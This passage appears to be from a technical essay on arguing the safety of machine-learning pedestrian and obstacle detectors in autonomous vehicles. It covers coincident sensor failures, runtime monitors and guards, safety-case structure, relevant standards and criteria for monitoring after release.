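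The effect grows with the number of channels. Suppose that each of the freight train's six channels misses 50% of the hardest 1% of obstacles and about 3.5% of the rest, so the average is still 4%. The probability that all six miss the same obstacle is then 0.01 × 0.5⁶, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. The hazard rate is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 130 times the limit and 38,000 times the claimed figure. If the channels missed only 10% of the hardest obstacles, the system would stay well within the limit. The safety claim depends on how the channels perform on the hardest obstacles, which their average miss rates do not show.

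Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, but it can be negative if each method does well on the inputs where the other does badly. In the invented example, if the hard 1% of images for one channel doesn't overlap with the hard 1% for the other, the joint miss rate falls to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, about a sixth of the rate predicted by assuming independence.

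This supports the Bremen choice of combining a network with conventional software, because two networks trained on similar images would probably do badly on the same ones. Sensors that work on different physical principles should help more, and the Bremen researchers suggest adding radar or laser scanners. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a channel that listens for approaching hazards. In an experiment that degraded the camera's view in steps, a vision-only system's awareness of hazards fell to 0.03 on a scale up to 1. With sound added, it stayed above 0.87. But a microphone can't detect a silent obstacle such as a fallen tree, so the freight train would still depend on its other channels for many obstacles.

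### Monitors for unfamiliar or doubtful inputs

A monitor only has to recognise when the detector's answer may be wrong, which doesn't require recognising the obstacle itself. According to Ferreira and colleagues, some monitors are part of the network, such as an option to reject an image instead of classifying it. Others are separate and examine the incoming image, the network's internal activity or its output. The network's confidence score is not enough, because a network can be wrong with high confidence.

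Much research on monitors aims to flag images that differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues object that a model can be right about an unfamiliar image. A detector may correctly report a pedestrian in a coat unlike any in its training set, and a monitor that flags her raises a false alarm. Models also make mistakes on familiar kinds of images. The best ImageNet classifier they cite still gave a wrong first answer for about 9% of test images, although the test images came from the same source as the training images. A check for unfamiliarity would miss many such errors. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging a monitor by how many wrong answers it catches.

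The vehicle's reaction has to suit the problem. If a camera has failed, the vehicle can switch to a backup sensor. If an object belongs to none of the detector's classes, waiting for a better classification won't help, so the vehicle has to slow down or stop.

Let m be the probability that the detector misses a person, and c the monitor's coverage, which is the share of those misses that it catches in time. The remaining miss rate is

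m × (1 − c).

In the shuttle example, perception may miss at most one person in 20,000. A camera detector that misses 0.5% of people could meet this limit without the laser scanner if a monitor caught 99% of its misses. The developers must measure that 99% on images where the detector has failed. A monitor that catches 99% of artificially blurred images may catch far fewer of the detector's actual misses, particularly if it uses the same camera.

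False alarms count against a different part of the budget, which allows the shuttle to cause at most 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour by braking hard unnecessarily. If one in a million such brakings kills someone, the shuttle may brake hard unnecessarily only once in 100 hours. A monitor that checks ten images a second can then raise a false alarm on only about one image in 3.6 million, if each alarm triggers hard braking. A gentler reaction, such as slowing down, permits far more false alarms but may come too late for someone close to the vehicle.

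*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) starts from a worked example in ISO 21448 of a limit on false braking. An emergency braking system may brake without cause no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The average distance between these collisions is calculated from traffic statistics by dividing the total distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of such collisions. Betschinske and colleagues call this limit cautious in one respect, because not every unnecessary braking leads to a collision.

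Current monitors can be very far from such limits. In *Evidence of Absence*, an existing acoustic method detected every hidden approach before the hazard came into view, but raised 350 false alarms per hour. The proposed method reduced these to 107 per hour but detected only 88% of approaches, on average 1.7 seconds before the hazard was visible. The estimate of 107 is imprecise (95% interval 19 to 214) because the recordings contained only about six minutes without a hazard. Even 19 false alarms per hour would be too many for a car to brake hard at each one.

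### When a better controller makes its monitor less effective

Monitors seem to let developers avoid repeated testing. A developer could measure the monitor's coverage, c, once and then, after each retraining, measure only how often the learned part creates a dangerous situation. Multiplying that rate by 1 − c would give the new accident rate.

This fails because coverage depends on which dangerous situations arise. Suppose that the controller, the software that drives the car, creates 80 simple situations and 20 difficult ones in a given period, and that the monitor resolves 95% of the simple ones and 20% of the difficult ones. There are 4 + 16 = 20 crashes, so the coverage is 80%. Retraining then reduces the simple situations to 10 but increases the difficult ones to 25. There are now 20.5 crashes, slightly more than before, because the coverage has fallen to 41%. A developer who assumed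 that it was still 80% would expect only seven crashes from the 35 situations.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli looked for this effect in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive by reinforcement learning, which rewards good driving, and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor used no machine learning and stayed the same throughout. It estimated the distance and speed of objects ahead from simulated laser measurements, and braked if a collision was imminent.

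The researchers first ran each of the five controllers without the monitor through 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. They then replayed the same runs with the monitor, allowing it to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, to see which crashes it would have prevented. The results below are for traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles.

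| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

On its own, the controller from stage 5 crashed 26% less often than the one from stage 2. When both had the monitor, it crashed 18% more often. The direction was the same at all four traffic levels, though the increase was only 4% in the lightest traffic. Averaged over the levels, the accident rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. A developer who had reused the coverage from stage 2 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

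The monitor still helped every controller, and the car was safer at stage 5 than at stage 1. But the brakes worked only just before a crash that would otherwise have happened, so false alarms at other times had no effect, and the experiment could not show any harm from the monitor. In the two heaviest traffic levels, false alarms doubled from 0.4% to 0.8% of time steps between stages 1 and 5. At ten steps a second, 0.8% is almost 300 false alarms per hour, and on a real road some of them could have caused rear-end collisions.

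Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. They followed a single training run, and even the best controller crashed every two to three kilometres without the monitor. Their controller did everything from perception to steering, so the study didn't isolate perception errors. The mechanism still applies to a pedestrian detector, because retraining may remove the misses that the monitor would have caught and leave those that the monitor also misses.

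Developers therefore need to measure the monitor's coverage again on each new detector's misses, and this becomes harder as the detector improves. At a miss rate of 0.5%, 20,000 encounters yield about 100 misses to test the monitor on. If the next version misses 0.05%, the same number of encounters yields about ten.

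## Arguing the error rate in a safety case

A measured miss rate supports the claim that a vehicle is safe only if the developer connects it to a limit on harm and explains why the measurement can be trusted. The safety case sets out both arguments, and an assessor will look for its weakest step.

### A short case for one detector

The hypothetical shuttle from the fault tree may cause at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Its camera detector may miss 0.5% of the people who step into its path, as long as the laser scanner misses no more than 1%. Suppose that the developers stage 1,600 independent encounters, decide beforehand to accept up to three misses, and observe exactly three. The measured rate is 0.19%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.48%. Their safety case might look like this:

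| Part of the case | What the developers state | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In its approved conditions, the camera detector overlooks at most 0.5% of people who step into the shuttle's path | What counts as a person |
| Assumptions about use | The route is fixed, with daylight and no heavy rain; someone steps into the path once in 100 hours; the scanner misses at most 1% | How often people step into the path |
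| Why the rate suffices | 0.5% × 1% is one person in 20,000, the most that the risk limit allows | The two sensors miss independently |
| Evidence | Three misses in 1,600 staged encounters | Staged encounters resemble real ones |
| Grounds for trusting the evidence | The test data are fresh; people checked the labels against scanner data; the network ran on the shuttle's own processor; reviewers compared the tests with a list of conditions on the route | The list is complete |

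*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) sorts doubts about a safety case into three kinds. An assessor can doubt the context (whether the background information is valid), the evidence (whether it is sound and relevant) or the inference (whether the conclusion follows). The paper also grades uncertainty on four levels, adapted from the economist Sheila Dow. Level 1 is chance, and level 2 is the statistical confidence in an estimate. Level 3 concerns how complete and relevant the evidence is, and level 4 concerns how well anyone understands the structure that produced it. The upper bound of 0.48% deals with levels 1 and 2. Ten times as many staged encounters would tighten the bound but would not reduce the uncertainty at levels 3 and 4.

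The context of the claim is uncertain because nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like. Burton and Herd rate this uncertainty as potentially severe. One of their remedies is to simplify the requirement so that the system must detect every obstacle, human or not. This suits a slow shuttle, which can stop for a cardboard box without much harm, better than a car on a motorway.

The assumption about frequency is also context, and it can be wrong by a large factor. If the route passes a school where someone steps out once an hour, the permitted miss rate for the two sensors together falls from one in 20,000 to one in two million, even though the detector and its test result haven't changed.

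The doubt in the third row of the table is about inference. Suppose that the scanner misses 1% of people overall but half of those whom the camera misses. Each sensor would pass its own test, but together they would miss one person in 400, which is 50 times the limit. The 1,600 encounters can't rule this out, because they include only three camera misses, too few to show how often the scanner misses the people whom the camera misses.

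The last two rows concern evidence. The people in a staged encounter are probably healthy adults who know that a shuttle is coming, and a review against a list of conditions finds gaps only in the conditions someone thought to list. The table also mentions the shuttle's own processor because a network may behave differently there than on the development computer. The causes Burton and Herd name include differences in numerical precision and the removal of parts of the network to save computing resources.

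A developer may want to strengthen the safety case by adding a monitor that flags unfamiliar images. In the pedestrian example that Burton and Herd analyse, this raises all three kinds of doubt. Nobody can say exactly which images are unfamiliar without a good definition of the familiar ones. Unfamiliar images are rare, so evidence that the monitor catches them has to come partly from synthetic or altered images. It is also uncertain how many of the detector's errors unfamiliar images cause.

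Burton and Herd conclude that a convincing argument may be possible if the system is well understood, or if its surroundings and task are. If neither condition holds, they consider such an argument inconceivable with the methods of 2023. A shuttle on a fixed route can plausibly meet the second condition. A robotaxi that uses deep networks in an open city doesn't obviously meet either, yet robotaxis carry passengers with good crash statistics. Burton and Herd may have been too pessimistic, or regulators may accept a service on its record when its safety argument is incomplete.

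### How AMLAS carries a requirement down to the data

The table starts from a claim about the detector, but someone has to derive that claim from a requirement on the vehicle and then turn it into instructions for the people who collect images. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a method for this from the University of York, called AMLAS. It has six stages, which for the shuttle could look like this:

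1. **Scoping.** The team takes over a safety requirement from the hazard analysis, such as "the shuttle stops for any person in its path". It records what part the camera detector plays, what the scanner covers and where the shuttle drives.
2. **Requirements.** The team translates this into requirements on the model, for instance at most 0.5% misses per encounter, also with raindrops on the lens. It has to show that the translation is equivalent to the original.
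3. **Data.** It specifies what the training, validation and test images must contain, such as people stepping out from between parked cars and people in wheelchairs.
4. **Learning.** It chooses a type of model, trains it and records why these choices should satisfy the requirements.
5. **Verification.** It tests the model on inputs that training did not use.
6. **Deployment.** It installs the model and checks whether the shuttle as a whole still meets the requirement from stage 1.

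Each stage comes with a template for the matching part of the safety case. The templates are diagrams whose boxes for claims, evidence and assumptions have blanks for project details. The team works through the stages repeatedly. For example, if verification reveals misses in low sun, the team can tighten the robustness requirement in stage 2 and collect more low-sun images in stage 3.

Paterson and colleagues' example of a road-sign detector shows why stage 2 requires care. A car on a motorway may classify a sign correctly but misjudge its location, and then stop on the main carriageway for a sign that applies only to vehicles taking the exit. A requirement that covered only the sign's class would permit this error. Confusing a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph sign can also be far more dangerous than some other misclassifications.

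AMLAS takes the system requirement as its input, so a mistake in the hazard analysis carries through all six stages. Paterson and colleagues also warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous, which is one reason they publish explicit templates. The quality of a completed template still depends on what the team puts in it. The template can require a justification for the 0.5% figure, but the team has to find one.

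### Whether a number can bear the weight

Pai argues that a learned component needs a numerical target derived from the risk limit, and expects aviation regulators to demand one alongside rigorous development. The best argument for a target is that without one, a developer who reports a recall of 0.9 cannot explain why 0.9 is enough and 0.8 is not.

Established practice admits only hardware failures as basic events in a quantitative fault tree. Pai argues that a network's errors can also be included, since the tree's arithmetic works with any probability and a network has a failure probability because its inputs vary. A low error rate on normal images could hide fragility on abnormal ones, such as pictures taken through a dirty lens, so Pai would include abnormal inputs in the stated operating conditions and divide the permitted error rate between poor generalisation on normal inputs and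 lack of robustness on abnormal ones. With invented shares, the runway sign detector's permitted 12.4% might be divided into 8.4% for poor generalisation and 4% for lack of robustness. This approach is sensible, but it requires an estimate of how often lenses are dirty.

The doubts at levels 3 and 4 still apply to the number. If the test uses the wrong encounters, a correctly derived target and a correctly calculated bound still give a false conclusion. Pai accepts part of this and leaves robust validation of the method to future work.

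Burton and Herd agree that safety arguments for machine learning need statistics, but point out that the strength of those statistics depends on qualitative assumptions. They want developers to investigate why errors occur and use the findings to choose data, requirements and tests. Burton had the same aim in an earlier causal model, which uses a structured analysis to combine four categories of evidence.

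Analyzing the causes of the shuttle's three misses helps show whether its average error rate would apply on other roads. The upper bound is 0.48% whatever the causes. But if all three misses were people crouching to tie a shoelace, that bound would depend on how often people crouch, and the true rate could be several times higher beside a playground. If the misses had nothing in common, the average would be easier to trust on a new stretch of road.

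Qualitative arguments are usually criticised for leaving it unclear how much risk is being accepted. Burton and Herd concede that the level of residual risk in a mixed argument is not always obvious and often depends on expert judgement. Pai adds that they call for valid safety metrics and limits without indicating how to derive them. This is a fair criticism of their method, but not a reason to drop the analysis of causes. A team could derive its target as Pai proposes and then use Burton and Herd's list of doubts to challenge the evidence for it.

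Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), are more sceptical. They doubt that anyone can assure an opaque network well enough for serious risks, and they want designs that depend on it as little as possible. If a system has run for n hours without a failure, that testing alone gives only even odds that it will run for another n. But if engineers have examined a conventional design and are 95% confident that it has no faults, the same n hours support a prediction of about 10n more, according to a statistical result that Bloomfield and Rushby cite. Ten thousand hours of failure-free testing can then cover the first 100,000 hours of service, and the experience from those hours supports the next, longer period.

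Nobody understands a network's workings well enough to have the initial 95% confidence, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, which are monitors simpler than the system they check. Engineers can build and assure some guards by conventional methods.

A good guard also removes the weakest inference from the shuttle's safety case. The shuttle misses a person only if the network and the guard both do, so it can't miss people more often than the guard alone does. If the guard misses at most one person in 20,000, the shuttle meets its limit for missed people however bad the network is, and nobody has to assume that errors are independent. The present scanner's miss rate of 1% is 200 times too high for this.

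Most guards also have to perceive something, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. A guard that protects pedestrians has to detect them, although one that keeps a drone inside a permitted volume of air needs only a navigation system. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss automatic emergency braking as a crude guard for self-driving cars and note that it mainly prevents forward collisions, whereas one analysis of 5.9 million accidents by human drivers sorted them into 37 categories. Emergency braking also would not have prevented any of the dozens of times that robotaxis got in the way of emergency services in San Francisco.

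They propose using several layers, as nuclear power stations do. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a conventionally assured shutdown system is the last resort. In a car, a second learned system could handle most of the first one's errors, so that the crude guard rarely has to act. The error rate of the learned part still matters, but the requirement is much less strict. Suppose the shuttle had an adequate guard and a network that missed 5% of people. With one person in the path every 100 hours, the guard would have to make an emergency stop once every 2,000 hours, and 60 encounters without a miss would be enough to support the 5% figure.

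This is the most convincing of the three approaches for a slow shuttle that may stop for anything. It is much less convincing for a car at motorway speed, because no conventional guard can reliably distinguish a person from a shadow far enough ahead. The developer of such a car needs both the derived number and the analysis of causes, and will still have doubts.

### What standards ask for

Developers of road vehicles can now use ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles that was still in preparation when Burton and Herd wrote. It complements ISO 26262, on faults, and ISO 21448, on functional insufficiencies, and does not prescribe an error rate. ISO 21448 allows either qualitative or quantitative thresholds for accepting a risk, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026).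 The developer has to break the chosen criterion down into measurable targets for classes of scenarios, with the statistical confidence needed to show that the system meets them. This process will usually include a numerical error rate, which the developer sets.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm also warn against skipping further safety analysis of a component because it has no integrity level under ISO 26262, as some developers do. The standard assigns no level if a malfunction of the component poses little risk. Their example is a driver-assistance system that permits hands-off driving only on suitable roads. If the perception system misclassifies an unsuitable road as suitable, the driver may let go of the wheel when steering is still necessary. In their analysis of faults, the researchers assigned no integrity level because the driver remains responsible, but in their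 analysis of insufficiencies they found a possible severe injury that the driver could not always prevent. They assumed, rather than calculated, that the remaining risk was too high, so the example shows only that the second analysis is necessary.

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but sets no universal error rate. Bloomfield and Rushby note its extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, measurements that test the safety case's claims during operation.

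EASA, the European aviation regulator, issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. Pai reads it as proposing that developers relate a model's performance metrics to the aircraft's numerical safety objectives. This comes closer to an error-rate requirement than the road standards do. But Pai criticises the guidance for leaving open how to derive requirements from an objective, which metrics to choose and which values are acceptable.

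A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a fuller aviation standard, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. The draft was open for comment until mid-September 2025. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) gives its title as a "process standard" for development and certification approval. In an August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but a EUROCAE list of deliverables gave a target of 31 December 2026. The word "process" suggests a focus on how developers work. Numerical objectives may still play a part, since Pai reports that elements of the method for deriving them have informed the committee.

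### When one network does the driving

All of these approaches require a perception output that someone can compare with the truth. Some developers instead train a single end-to-end network to turn sensor data directly into steering and braking, or into a planned path. Such a network need not produce a list of pedestrians, and without that list there are no missed pedestrians to count.

The developer can still count unsafe actions. In the sum that defines adequacy, the indicator would equal 1 whenever the vehicle does something that the safety goal forbids in that situation, whatever the cause. This count measures safety more directly than a miss rate does, because a late detection counts only if the shuttle fails to stop. It also simplifies the fault tree, since the shuttle's designers could merge the shares for missed people, false obstacles and unsafe paths into a single budget of 7 ×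 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour.

Feeding both sensors into one network requires a much larger test. With separate sensors, 600 encounters for the camera and 300 for the scanner could be enough, provided that the two fail independently. With one network, the developers can't divide the requirement between the sensors, so they need the full 60,000 encounters in which the shuttle stops correctly.

Recordings are also less useful for testing an end-to-end network. When the network brakes earlier than the recorded vehicle did, the rest of the footage no longer shows what the network's cameras would see. The developers need a test track or a simulator that responds to each action. If they use a simulator, they have to argue that its images and road users are realistic enough. Terrosi and colleagues tested their learned controller in such a simulator.

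Some end-to-end driving networks also output a list of detected objects for engineers to inspect. A low miss rate in this list is weak evidence of safety unless the developers show that the network's driving depends on the list. The network might list a pedestrian and still fail to brake, or brake for a pedestrian it did not list.

In several of the designs that Bloomfield and Rushby compare, a guard checks the planned action against the primary system's model of the surroundings. An end-to-end network may not provide such a model, so the guard needs its own perception, preferably with its own sensors. Separate perception is a good idea even when the primary system does provide a model, because a guard that relies on that model can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from it.

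### Checking the claim after release

The developer can begin to check the safety case's predictions about the road on the first day of service. Suppose 25 shuttles each run eleven hours a day, or about 100,000 hours a year in total. In a year they should meet about 1,000 people in their path, and at the permitted rate of 0.5%, the cameras would miss about five of them. The developer will learn of most of these misses because the scanner will detect the person the camera did not report.

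If the true miss rate were the permitted 0.5%, the chance of ten or more misses in a year would be only 3%, so the operator could treat ten misses as the signal that the claim is wrong. But if the true rate were twice that, the count would reach ten in only about 54% of years, so counting misses is a slow way to discover that a detector is worse than claimed.

Other signs appear sooner. If people step into the path every 25 hours instead of every 100, the operator will count about 77 encounters in the first week instead of 19, and the risk is four times what the safety case assumed. The operator can also track the claims that support the main one. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should keep one metre from pedestrians. Frequent violations by one car may mean it has a dirty or faulty sensor, whereas frequent violations across the fleet point to a flaw in the system or its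 safety case.

Comparing the two sensors does not reveal a person whom both miss, so the operator learns of such a miss from a collision, a near miss or a complaint. At the permitted rate of one in 20,000, a fleet with 1,000 encounters a year would overlook someone once in 20 years on average. If the claim were true, the chance of a miss in the first year would be about 5%, so a single case that year is reason enough to stop the shuttles until someone has found the cause.

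Operators should fix such criteria before release, when they are not yet under pressure to explain an incident away. Burton and Herd include procedures for halting or restricting the system among the claims that a safety case has to support. For the shuttle, the criteria could be:

| What the operator observes | Response |
|---|---|
| Both sensors miss the same person | Stop the whole fleet and investigate |
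| The cameras miss ten or more people in 1,000 encounters | Reduce speed, find the causes and repeat the tests |
| Several misses share a cause, such as low sun | Suspend service in those conditions |
| People step into the path more often than assumed | Slow down on the stretches concerned and recalculate the permitted miss rate |
| One shuttle keeps too little distance far more often than the others | Withdraw that shuttle and check its sensors |

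A fleet does not always have to stop operating when a fault is found. Aviation regulators normally order a correction or a workaround and ground a fleet only in extreme cases, as the US regulator did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. This result probably applies less well to a learned model, because retraining to remove a known error can add new ones. Burton and Herd therefore require evidence that an update which improves one property does not unacceptably worsen another.

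If experience contradicts an assumption, they would keep the system restricted or out of service until the developers have a new argument that accounts for the finding. Good experience can justify looser restrictions, such as letting the shuttle run at dusk, but the developers then have to go through the safety case again, because none of the 1,600 encounters happened then.
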